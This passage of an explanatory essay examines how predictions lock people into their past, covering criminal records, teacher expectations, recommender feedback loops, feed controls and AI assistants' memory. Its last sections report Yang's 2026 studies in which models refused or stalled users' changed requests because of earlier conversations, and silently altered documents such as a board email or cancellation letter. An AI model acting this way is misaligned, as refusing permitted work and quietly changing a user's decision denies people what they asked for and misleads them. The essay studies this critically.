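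Laufer calls his results "purely theoretical", and the model assumes the feedback instead of testing for it. Someone who settles at 90% in the model stays there for life, whereas in North Carolina even people with extensive records eventually had low risks if they stayed out of trouble. Adding clean time to a tool would weaken the loop, but only for people who manage to avoid a new arrest or conviction.

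### Teachers' expectations and dropout warnings

An experiment at a California primary school tested whether a prediction can affect someone through another person's expectations. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, who described it in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), told teachers that a test had identified about a fifth of the pupils as likely to make rapid progress, although they had picked the names at random. Over the year, those pupils gained about four IQ points more than the others. The difference was about 15 points in the first grade and ten in the second, and small or absent in the higher grades.

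The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that the IQ test was unreliable for the youngest children, whose classes showed the largest effects. Some of these children had implausible scores. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 similar experiments and found that the effect was largest when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less, and close to zero when they had known them longer. In a 2005 review, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations do affect pupils, but that the effects are usually small and tend to fade. They also concluded that expectations match later results mostly because teachers judge pupils accurately. The effects may be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

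A warning system is most likely to have such an effect if it gives teachers a score before they meet the pupil. But Rosenthal and Jacobson gave teachers only favourable predictions, so their results don't show that an unfavourable score would harm pupils as much as a favourable one helps them.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System flags pupils who seem unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them early. Perdomo and three colleagues evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data, and found that it ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To see whether the warnings helped, they compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories. The higher-risk label might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

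That is weak evidence of a benefit, and no sign that the label made pupils drop out. This is likely because many schools did little with the warnings. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used student data to decide whom to help and how, and graduation rates rose by seven points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so the advising may account for most of the rise.

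### What a decisive trial would look like

Of the systems considered here, only the criminal record has been shown to strongly increase the behaviour it predicts, and only for people who get their first record in a borderline case. It is plausible but unproven that bail and parole scores also cause the behaviour they predict. An employer's score that draws on an old charge could well keep the warehouse applicant from getting a job, but nobody has shown that being turned down after twelve clean years would lead him to offend. In schools, expectations can have a small effect, which might be larger for groups that already face prejudice.

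A trial could settle whether a particular score causes the behaviour it predicts. A court or probation service would calculate the score for everyone but show it to decision-makers in only half of the cases, chosen at random. Researchers would then track what people did, as well as what officials decided. Randomising whole courts or offices would be safer, because a judge who sees half the scores may learn to guess the rest. For hiring, a background-check company could withhold its scores for a random half of real applicants and compare the two groups' later jobs and arrests.

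The people without visible scores would also be useful for retraining the tool, since the old scores haven't influenced their outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) suggests keeping such a hold-out group for this purpose.

The trial would have to be large. If about 40% of people reoffend, detecting a change of three percentage points takes roughly 4,200 people in each group, and more if whole courts are randomised. The early results from Dane County came from less than a quarter as many people in total, so they make a very large effect on behaviour unlikely but could easily have missed a three-point effect.

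## Whether recommenders hold people to their earlier tastes

A video platform can run such a trial far more easily than a court can, because it can change the feeds of thousands of randomly chosen users and see what they watch that same evening. Some of these experiments provide evidence on whether recommenders cause lock-in, which happens when a system's picture of a person's past makes it harder for them to act differently or be treated differently.

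### How old clicks shape a new feed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how one of China's largest short-video platforms builds a feed. The system selects several million candidates from billions of videos and scores each one by predicting how long the user would watch it and whether they would like or share it. The predictions draw on the user's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the tastes the system has inferred from past behaviour. The system sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone and updates the embedding based on what the user does with them. Users can't respond to videos they never receive, so a system that underestimates somebody's interest in a topic gets little evidence of its mistake.

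Suppose the warehouse applicant's profile contains 900 finished racing clips and 100 finished stock-control videos. His tastes have since changed, and he now finishes 60% of the stock-control videos he sees but only 30% of the racing clips. A simple recommender shows him 100 videos a day, divided in proportion to the finished videos in his profile. On the first day he finishes 27 of 90 racing clips and 6 of 10 stock-control videos. If the recommender counts only finished videos, the new data seem to show that he prefers racing by more than four to one, although he is twice as likely to finish a stock-control video.

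How fast his feed catches up depends on how long old videos count. If they count forever, stock control takes a little over a year to reach half of his feed. If each finished video loses 5% of its weight every day, it takes about two months. If only the previous day counts, it takes four days. But if the recommender shows only the topic with the most finished videos, he will never see stock control. A better system would compare the videos he finished with the videos it showed him, and would soon detect the 60%, as long as it showed him some stock control videos.

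In this example, the profile lags behind a man who has already changed. A feed might also change the man. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulate this with a simple rule. A user's interest in a topic is a number μ, and the chance of a click is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ))

μ rises by a small amount with each click and falls by the same amount each time the user ignores the topic. Suppose the man starts with a 60% chance of finishing a racing clip and a 50% chance of finishing a stock-control video, and the system shows him only racing. If μ moves in steps of 0.01 and he finishes clips at the expected rate, his chance of finishing a racing clip rises to about 74% after 200 clips and 92% after 400. The profile remains accurate throughout, even as he becomes much keener on racing.

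More accurate predictions would fix a profile that lags behind a person's current tastes, but they wouldn't help someone whose feed is changing their tastes, and could speed up that change.

### Theories of the loop

Much of the theory comes from simulations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney and colleagues (2017) simulated recommenders that learn from clicks their own recommendations had influenced. This made users' behaviour more alike without making them better off. *T-RECS* (2021), in its account of a later re-simulation, explains that the comparison is with a feed that perfectly matches each user's underlying tastes. So a recommender may pull people towards what everyone else watches as well as towards their own earlier tastes.

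Jiang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in a topic drifts arbitrarily far from where it started if the recommender keeps showing that topic forever. On their account, whether this happens depends on the user, and the recommender affects only how fast. In their simulations, a system that knew the user's interests perfectly pushed them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn them, and random recommendations were slowest. Adding some randomness usually slows the drift, but it can also speed it up by helping the system find whatever engages the user most. The strongest version of the proof assumes that a high interest tends to keep rising, which doesn't hold for people who get bored with a favorite topic.

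A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks might also score better by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, just as the exaggerated risk score lowered its own error. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, warn that a system may do this under one training method but not under another. Their argument shows that the incentive can exist, but not that any platform's recommender acts on it.

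In models of "biased assimilation", people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Such a population can split into opposing camps even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) applied this idea to personalised feeds. In its model, many simple recommenders end up satisfying users because the users come to like what they are shown. A user's satisfaction with a feed is therefore poor evidence that the feed matched their original tastes.

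Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting how a recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. Designers would then penalise the recommender for moving users away from "safe" preferences, such as those they started with or those they would have developed with a random feed. In simulations, the penalised systems stayed much closer to the safe preferences. The method needs a model of how people choose, which nobody can check by observing preferences directly. If designers use starting preferences as the benchmark, they will also penalise a feed that helps a man lose interest in racing. The random feed is a better benchmark for him because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway.

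*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) varies the range of positions in the available content, from two opposite extremes to a wide spread. Whether the feedback loop between the recommender and its users polarises them depends partly on this range, which helps explain why earlier models disagreed.

### What experiments on real platforms found

Luo and colleagues studied a platform that interrupted its own recommendation loop. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users, and stopped once a user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received one of the videos, versus 2% of the second.

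The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and overall use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. People's feeds had also changed. For example, games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, while the share of videos about books fell.

Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and related topics. It rarely showed them such videos, so their ordinary behaviour gave it no evidence to update on, a state the researchers call an "inaction zone". One extra video supplied that evidence. Users also played a larger share of their recommended videos in almost every category. Better matching explains this more easily than the other possibility, that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities and changed what people wanted. The result is good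 evidence that a profile can miss a taste for a long time. It is less clear that the users benefited from the correction, since many of them spent the extra time on the app in the middle of the night.

A much larger experiment found that improving a recommender slightly increased the variety of what people watched. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups among 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the existing recommender, and the other received every improvement Netflix made during the test. With the improvements, subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles, while total plays rose by only 0.62%. Viewing also shifted from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, and a standard index of concentration fell by 1.2%.

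All six researchers worked for Netflix, but the random assignment and the size of the experiment make its results hard to dismiss. The main limitation is that both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment can't show what people would watch without a profile. Viewing could also become less concentrated across all subscribers while each person's range narrows. The rise in distinct titles suggests that this didn't happen, though a person could watch more titles of the same kind.

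Other field studies point in both directions:

- In a test at a news publisher, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalisation spread paying readers' clicks slightly more evenly across the sections.
- Two older studies, which *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) summarises, found slightly narrower recommendations on a film site and no strong evidence of a filter bubble on Google News.
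- A 2015 study of Facebook, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit what they saw.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes one reason for the conflict: a recommender can lead each person to explore more while leading everyone to the same things. Researchers may then find more variety when they measure individuals and less when they measure the whole market.

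Together, these studies don't support the idea that recommenders generally narrow people's tastes by much. But most of them measure variety, and a varied feed can still be out of date. For example, the warehouse applicant could get racing, football and comedy when he wants material on stock control. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes retraining a recommender on new data and measuring how well it retains old patterns and how quickly it adapts to new ones, which is a more relevant test. Platforms could publish these figures for users whose behaviour has changed sharply.

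### Exploring, forgetting and asking

A recommender can reserve part of the feed for exploration, showing things it isn't sure the user will like. If it showed the man five stock-control videos a day, he would finish about three, and the system could notice his new interest within a week or two. Users would also see more they don't want. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) used an experiment with randomised feeds to estimate how different amounts of random content would affect the sharing of toxic posts. Once at least 80% of the feed was random, toxic users shared far fewer such posts, but mainly because they used the platform less. Finding a new interest in stock control should take much less randomness.

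Discounting old clicks is easier, and in the two-topic example it cut the delay from over a year to two months. But discounting them quickly also erases interests that come and go. Someone who watches racing only during the season would have to click on it again every spring before the recommender suggested it.

Clicks also can't show what somebody would like to be interested in. A man may watch racing clips every night and wish he watched something else, and the simplest way to find out is to ask him. TikTok has a "Manage Topics" control that turns a subject up or down, according to Netsafe's *Control your scroll*. But people often try to change a feed by acting differently instead. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), participants described 29 attempts to get more varied content. They deliberately changed what they clicked or searched for in 24 of them, and used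 a control made for giving feedback in only five.

In a small 53-day trial, *Beyond Centralization* (2026) gave people a choice between standard recommendations and a more diverse ranking. Participants changed their settings 248 times. They clicked on 65% of the standard recommendations and 62% of the diverse ones. The higher click rate doesn't show that the standard feed served them better, because people who want to change their habits may not want a feed that gets more clicks.

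### Whether "Not Interested" works

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts, each simulating an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching only those on the topic. By the end, betting made up 44.5% of the betting account's videos, compared with 1.5% for an account that simulated no interest.

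The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts, so that they could compare different responses to the same history. In a first test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". In 15 further runs, the "Not Interested" button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five. Users may not find the button, though, because it appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video.

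Some accounts then began to watch their old topic again. Of the 15 that had skipped it, 11 soon got significantly more videos on it than copies that went on skipping. Of the 15 that had used the button, 5 did. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse", but the test doesn't show that the old interest still affected TikTok's recommendations. A new account that started watching cooking videos would also get more of them. To detect lock-in, researchers would have to check whether videos on the old topic increase faster than they do for a new account with the same recent behaviour.

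Real users are also less consistent than automated accounts, and some report worse results. One user of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, quoted in *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026), clicked "not interested" every day and still got World Cup videos every day. Tests of this kind also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and found the situation had changed significantly.

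### Resets and feeds without profiles

A more drastic option is to start again. Grover and Wang, two TikTok product managers, say the app's refresh button shows people a feed as if they had just signed up. It leaves their settings and the accounts they follow unchanged. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a similar button, which also prompts users to review the accounts they follow. Fortune (2024) notes that Instagram's reset doesn't delete the user's data from the app.

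A reset should help someone whose profile lags behind their current interests. If the warehouse applicant's two topics started with equal weight, he would finish twice as many stock-control videos as racing clips on the first day, and his feed would shift toward stock control. A reset would do little for somebody who still clicks on the old topic, because the system starts personalising again straight away. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test the refresh button, and neither company's announcement includes evidence about how feeds look a month after a reset.

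European law goes further. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that isn't based on profiling (reproduced in Prighter, *Article 38*). Services count as very large if a tenth of the EU's population visits them every month, and the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the category in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board says that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the profiled one (EDPB, 2025).

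Getting platforms to comply has taken lawsuits. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025 because its apps made the choice of feed hard to find and didn't remember what users chose. A court ordered Meta to fix both problems, and an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the penalty for ignoring it. Two months after many users had received the new design, at least 4% still had the old one. Meta now appears to comply, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), but has taken the case to the Netherlands' highest court. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, has filed a complaint that YouTube makes its feed option unintuitive and hard to reach.

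It is also hard to verify that the option does anything. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviewed the audits that the Act requires. KPMG, which audited TikTok, couldn't get enough evidence to determine whether choosing an option had properly changed the recommendations throughout the period it examined.

Even if it works perfectly, a feed that doesn't use a profile may still reflect a person's past tastes. One common version shows posts from the accounts a person follows, which they may have chosen ten years ago. This feed isn't based on what they watched last year, but it also won't adapt if they have since taken up stock control.

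### Recovering from gambling or an eating disorder

Suppose a man stopped betting on sport six months ago after losing his savings, but he still watches betting videos whenever they appear. His profile is up to date in that it correctly predicts what he will watch, but it contains nothing about his decision to stop. People with eating disorders can face the same problem. Kaplan and colleagues cite research on weight-loss advertisements that kept reaching people with a history of disordered eating.

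Several of the usual remedies work badly for him. Exploration may put a betting video in his feed, and if he watches it, the system will treat betting as a neglected interest it has discovered. Discounting old clicks helps only if he stops making new ones. To use "Not Interested", he has to come across a betting video and react to it, and the automated accounts in the TikTok experiment watched each one before rejecting it. A reset would give him a new user's feed, which in that experiment had three betting videos in 200. At that rate, he would see six a day if he received about 400 videos, the daily average for users of the Chinese platform.

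One of the audit's results is somewhat encouraging. When accounts began watching betting videos again, the topic returned less often than cooking did, in two of five runs after skipping and one of five after "Not Interested". This might be because TikTok restricts gambling content or because it has less of it to show. But the audit used automated accounts, not people with an addiction, and even one video could matter a great deal to a man in recovery, however low the overall rate.

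TikTok limits repetition of dieting videos for everybody. Grover and Wang write that its systems look for several videos on themes such as extreme diets and replace some of them with videos on other topics. This protects people without the platform having to identify who has been ill. However, TikTok also limits how often it recommends videos about recovery, which some of the same people may want to see. A user who blocks every video that mentions eating disorders would lose the recovery videos too.

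The man who gave up betting probably needs a block that his own clicks can't undo. TikTok's keyword filters come close, since they stay in place after a refresh. Deleting all his data would remove such a block along with his old clicks, so a platform could instead delete his viewing history and keep his request not to see betting videos. It would also need to let him reverse that request, and could make him wait a week before the change takes effect, so that he can't lift the block on impulse just before a match.

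## Whether assistants with memory let users change direction

A man who has given up betting can tell an AI assistant so in one sentence, which he can't do with most video feeds. Whether the assistant then treats him differently depends partly on what happens to its older notes, and partly on whether the model does what he now asks when that conflicts with their earlier conversations.

### What the notes contain

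In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained it under European data-protection law. Each user had at least 100 conversations on record. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users.

Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they may have missed some, but they would have had to miss a great many to alter the finding that ChatGPT created most entries unprompted.

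About 52% of the entries held psychological information, such as what a user wanted, feared, intended or believed. One recorded a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 35% of the users had at least one entry with health information. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the entries, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

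Notes about a user's psychology are the most likely to mislead an assistant when that user is changing, because a fear can fade without the user mentioning it. If the warehouse applicant said two years ago that he was afraid of managing people, his assistant might still steer him away from supervisor jobs.

Most of the entries (84%) were grounded directly in what the user had said. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) found much more invention in a different test. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 made-up people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the person or describing their apartment. A separate model then judged whether the three facts supported each claim. The share of claims that rested on a stereotype or on nothing ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B.

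The two studies don't conflict, because in the first ChatGPT took notes on real conversations, while the second included tasks like describing a stranger's apartment from three facts, which nobody can do without inventing something. In the second study, the unsupported share ranged from 27% for concrete tasks like the gift to 59% for imaginative ones like the apartment.

Such guesses do more damage if a system saves them. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the 12 models maintain a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine added inferred traits at a steady rate, roughly 5 to 15 per round, and the five that accumulated them fastest removed at most 5% of the earlier ones. However, the pilot used only two made-up people, and its prompt told the models to preserve earlier entries, though two models replaced most of theirs anyway. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of what a model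 would do if its instructions favoured revision.

### What users can see and correct

Users can't correct an assistant's guess about them if they have never seen it, and the three main companies now have different ways of showing them what their assistants remember.

ChatGPT's saved memories could conflict. Thurrott (2026) quotes OpenAI's example of one memory that a user was training for a marathon and another that they had sprained an ankle. Both could be true, but the sprain would probably interrupt the training for some weeks. ChatGPT now shows users a written summary of what it remembers, which they can correct by typing in a change or highlighting a passage to edit. It may also list, below a response, the past chats, files or emails it drew on.

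According to OpenAI, the summary can leave out details, and the listed sources may not include everything that shaped a response. So even if the warehouse applicant finds nothing about night shifts in the summary, he can't be sure that ChatGPT won't bring them up.

To remove something completely, he has to delete the saved memory and the chat in which he first mentioned it, and then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off leaves his past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if he turns it back on. ChatGPT doesn't add anything from a temporary chat to memory unless he later saves the chat.

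Claude also saves information without being asked. According to Anthropic's help page, if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation will already reflect it. Each project has a separate memory, so a user can plan a career change in a new project without notes from the old ones. Since August 2026, users have been able to see, edit and delete what Claude remembers topic by topic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or political beliefs by default. Users can change this setting, but the change doesn't apply to earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

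Google has largely replaced Gemini's simple list of memories with an activity log, which makes memories harder to clean up, according to Grush (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*. In March 2026, Google launched a tool that lets people import their memories from another assistant. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the demonstration, in which a user pastes in text that the old assistant compiled. This saves users a lot of explaining, but it can also carry an old description of them to another company's assistant. Because users paste the text themselves, they can at least read it and cut what no longer fits.

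### How well systems keep up with change

Grush warns that an assistant may store a user's new religious views without removing the old ones and give answers that mix the two. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure such mistakes.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built one called Memora from simulated conversations with ten made-up professionals, covering a week, a month or a quarter. Most memory tests only check whether an answer includes the right facts. Memora also takes off points for outdated ones:

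score = max(0, P − w(1 − F))

P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and w is the outdated facts' share of all the items checked. Suppose the warehouse applicant asks for a note on his availability, and the test checks that the note includes two current facts and leaves out two outdated ones. If the note includes both current facts but also mentions one outdated fact, his old wish for night shifts, then P is 1, and F and w are both 0.5. The note scores 0.75, but an ordinary test would give it full marks.

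Recommendations depend most on current tastes. After a quarter's conversations, GPT-5.2 scored highest on them, with 53 out of 100, reading as much of the history as it could take in. LangMem, one of six add-on memory systems in the test, scored lowest, with 34. Scores ranged from 15 to 41 for recalling facts and from 1 to 11 for questions that required combining several facts. All six memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5.2, so comparing them with GPT-5.2 doesn't isolate the effect of add-on memory.

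Uddin and colleagues also checked by hand 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one case, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. The memory systems lost more points to outdated facts as the histories grew longer. Models without a memory system lost fewer, but only because the longer histories no longer fit in their context windows, so they missed current facts as well as old ones.

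Users state their preferences in Memora, but in real life people often reveal a change only through what they do. In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 months of activity for ten made-up people across 16 apps, including email, shopping and fitness. A memory system had to work out each person's attributes, habits and preferences from this activity. Attributes, such as an employer, change abruptly. Habits, such as morning runs before a marathon, may lapse when the occasion passes, and preferences drift slowly.

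Every three months, the researchers asked five systems about facts that had stayed the same and facts that had just changed. On preferences that had just changed, HippoRAG2 did best, averaging 68%, while the others averaged 56% to 59%. Most systems did well early on. A-Mem, for example, scored 89% at the first check for changes but only 39% at the last.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how the systems store new information. HippoRAG2 adds a new statement next to the old one, while A-Mem revises its existing note to include both, which gradually blurs them. But A-Mem was the best at remembering habits that hadn't changed, because each repetition strengthened the note. No system was best at both retaining information that was still true and updating information that had changed.

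Merging notes can also bury something that a person said only once. A single email showed that one simulated user preferred self-paced white papers and webinars. The memory system SimpleMem answered correctly about this preference at the first three checks. By the fifth, records of workshops and cooking had crowded out the email, and the system described the user as a hands-on learner. The first sign of a new direction is often likewise a single entry among many older ones, so a system that summarises by frequency will tend to detect a change late.

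Both benchmarks rely on simulated people. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,500 real conversations with chatbots. In one of its tasks, a model gets a set of memories and a new conversation and has to decide what to keep, add or modify. The F1 score is 1 if the model produces every correct entry and no wrong ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.78, and GPT-4.1-mini lowest, at 0.62.

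The best result is better than it looks, because agreement between two human annotators was only 0.84. But GPT-5.2 also generated the new conversations for this task, which may have given it an advantage.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether models could distinguish facts about a user from role-play. GPT-4.1-mini did so 26% of the time, and all seven memory systems built on it scored below 23%. Once a system has retrieved a memory, the model tends to rely on it too much. Grush experienced this almost six months after a pretend investment exercise. When he asked about real investments, his assistant told him how much one of the fake stocks had gained.

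These benchmarks test research systems and bare models, so their scores don't apply directly to the memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI has its own test of whether ChatGPT's memory stays accurate over time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that the score rose from 52.2% for the 2025 version to 75.1% for the 2026 version, a large improvement that still leaves about a quarter of the test unsolved.

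### What the remedies cost

Engineers have proposed several ways to stop old facts from crowding out new ones, and *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) combines most of them in one system. For each entry, the system records when the user said it and when the event happens. A note about tomorrow's flight expires after the flight, and a deadline is given more weight as it approaches.

The system also replaces facts. It files each one under a person and an attribute, such as "applicant, preferred shift", and a new fact under the same heading deactivates the old one. If a user who lives in Istanbul says he has moved to London, the system replaces Istanbul with London as his home, but it keeps Istanbul if he says only that he is thinking about moving.

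The system also gives old facts less weight when it decides what to retrieve, much as gradual discounting would do with convictions. Half-lives range from 4 days for practical arrangements to 19 days for facts about identity, such as where someone works. Preferences and habits share a half-life of 6 days. After 30 days, a preference has about 3% of its original weight and a fact about identity about 33%, although frequently used facts last longer. Six days seems short for a preference. Xie and colleagues treat preferences as slower to change than habits, so a designer who followed them would give preferences a longer half-life than habits.

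Mullick and Tüzün tested their system on 516 questions about fictional users whose circumstances had changed. It answered 31% correctly and made up answers to 13%, while Mem0, a memory system without these rules, answered 19% correctly and made up answers to 32%. But their system left 42% of the questions unanswered, compared with 29% for Mem0. Mullick and Tüzün wrote the questions themselves, and a language model graded the answers without human annotators checking the grades, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute figures.

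Putting dates on memory entries reduces recall the least, because the system doesn't have to delete anything. But the assistant may then retrieve both an old fact and a new one and have to choose between them. HippoRAG2, which keeps both, scored only 63% on changed preferences at the last check in DynamicMem.

An assistant that replaces old facts with new ones risks losing facts that are still true. On BEAM, an independently built benchmark, Mullick and Tüzün's system correctly answered 33 of 70 questions about updated facts, compared with 43 when all its rules were switched off. In the cases examined, the two versions disagreed on 12 questions. In ten of those, the system had filed facts under headings that were too broad and had deactivated the current one. For example, if it filed a man's evening course and his evening job under "evenings", news about the course could deactivate the record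 of his job.

On a third benchmark, LongMemEval, the rules lowered the score for updated facts from 85.9% to 79.5%. Mullick and Tüzün attribute the drop to the marking, which accepts an answer that mentions the old fact alongside the new one. Memora would penalize the same answer, so whether a remedy appears to help depends partly on whether the test penalizes outdated facts.

To test the effect of sorting facts by kind, the researchers compared the full system with a version that kept replacement and expiry but treated all facts alike. The two gave about the same number of correct answers. The full system cut the share of made-up answers from 24% to 12%, but it raised the share of questions left unanswered by about 16 percentage points, which would frustrate a user who wanted an answer every time.

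Letting users see and correct what an assistant remembers reduces recall only if they delete something true, but it takes their time and attention. Asking for a change in conversation is easier but less reliable. When simulated users took back something they had said, Mullick and Tüzün's system detected 19 of 40 retractions and cleanly removed the old information in only two. So a page where users can check that an entry is gone is still useful, even if the assistant also accepts corrections in chat.

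### When a request contradicts the earlier conversation

An assistant can have accurate notes and still not do what the user asks. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of earlier exchanges affecting how assistants and companion apps handled users' requests. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images he had already tried that day, pointed out that he had announced several final attempts before, called this procrastination and refused. Such reports show that the problem occurs but not how common it is, because people mostly post about unusual or annoying experiences.

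Yang then tested six models in a controlled setting. A simulated executive, who had removed a senior employee named Alex four months earlier, discussed the decision with the model for ten rounds. In some runs he stood by the removal, in some he wavered, and in others he came to regret it. He then asked for a document that went against the conversation. If he had stood firm or wavered, he asked for a letter offering Alex the job back. If he had come to regret the removal, he asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else. Yang ran each model 15 times with each of the three histories, for a total of 270 runs.

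In a second test, the model helped a founder think through taking a company public. At the end, the founder decided to stay private and asked for an email telling the board. Each model had 15 runs.

| Model | Documents about Alex delivered, of 45 | Delivered documents with unrequested changes | Stay-private email: faithful / altered / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
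| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the email) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

When the models didn't deliver a document about Alex, they asked the executive to explain or reconsider first in 49 cases and refused outright in 24. When they asked, they nearly always cited something specific about the executive, usually his own earlier statements. Kimi mostly refused, while Claude mostly asked him to reconsider.

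To check whether the models objected to the requests themselves, Yang sent the requests to five of the models without the earlier conversation. The models fulfilled all 130. The resistance therefore came from the earlier conversation, though for Kimi and GLM it also depended on what the executive wanted. They usually wrote the announcement ruling out Alex's return and resisted mainly when the executive wanted to take him back, while Claude resisted in both cases.

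Of the 197 documents about Alex that the models delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for. Most of these changes softened the message, and DeepSeek in particular often added apologies. The changes to the founder's email were more serious, because the altered versions announced a pause or delay instead of a decision to stay private. Only 9 of the 90 responses carried out the founder's decision. The 130 baseline requests were all about Alex, so they don't show how the models would have handled the founder's email without the earlier conversation.

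A model can disagree with a request and still fulfil it. After the request about Alex, the executive asked whether there was anything else he should hear. In 268 of 270 runs, the model gave a position based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 delivered every document and then gave such a position in all 45 of its runs.

The executive gave no reason for changing his mind, and Yang didn't test what happens when users explain. A human assistant might also ask a question if an employer suddenly reversed a position he had defended for ten rounds, but quietly sending the board a different decision would be harder to defend. The next section discusses whether an assistant should ever hold a user to an earlier wish.

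### Whether people notice an altered letter

In Yang's last study, 360 American adults managed a fictional $10,000 investment with a scripted assistant. They first used it to write a letter supporting a start-up. Then a leading investor pulled out most of their own money, and the participants decided to withdraw and asked for a letter cancelling their investment.

Of the 60 people whose assistant wrote the letter they had asked for, 53 sent it. A second group of 60 received a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without flagging the change, and 45 of them (75%) sent it. This second group rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision or change their minds than the first group did. In the other four groups, the assistant openly challenged the decision or asked whether the participant wanted its view. Only 47% to 61% of people in these groups sent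 a letter, but every letter they sent cancelled the investment.

Of the 45 people who sent the altered letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment and 11 still wanted to cancel, so the 75% is not the share of people who sent a letter they disagreed with. Because Yang asked only after they sent the letter, nobody can tell whether those 34 had changed their minds beforehand, accepted the letter's version or missed the difference.

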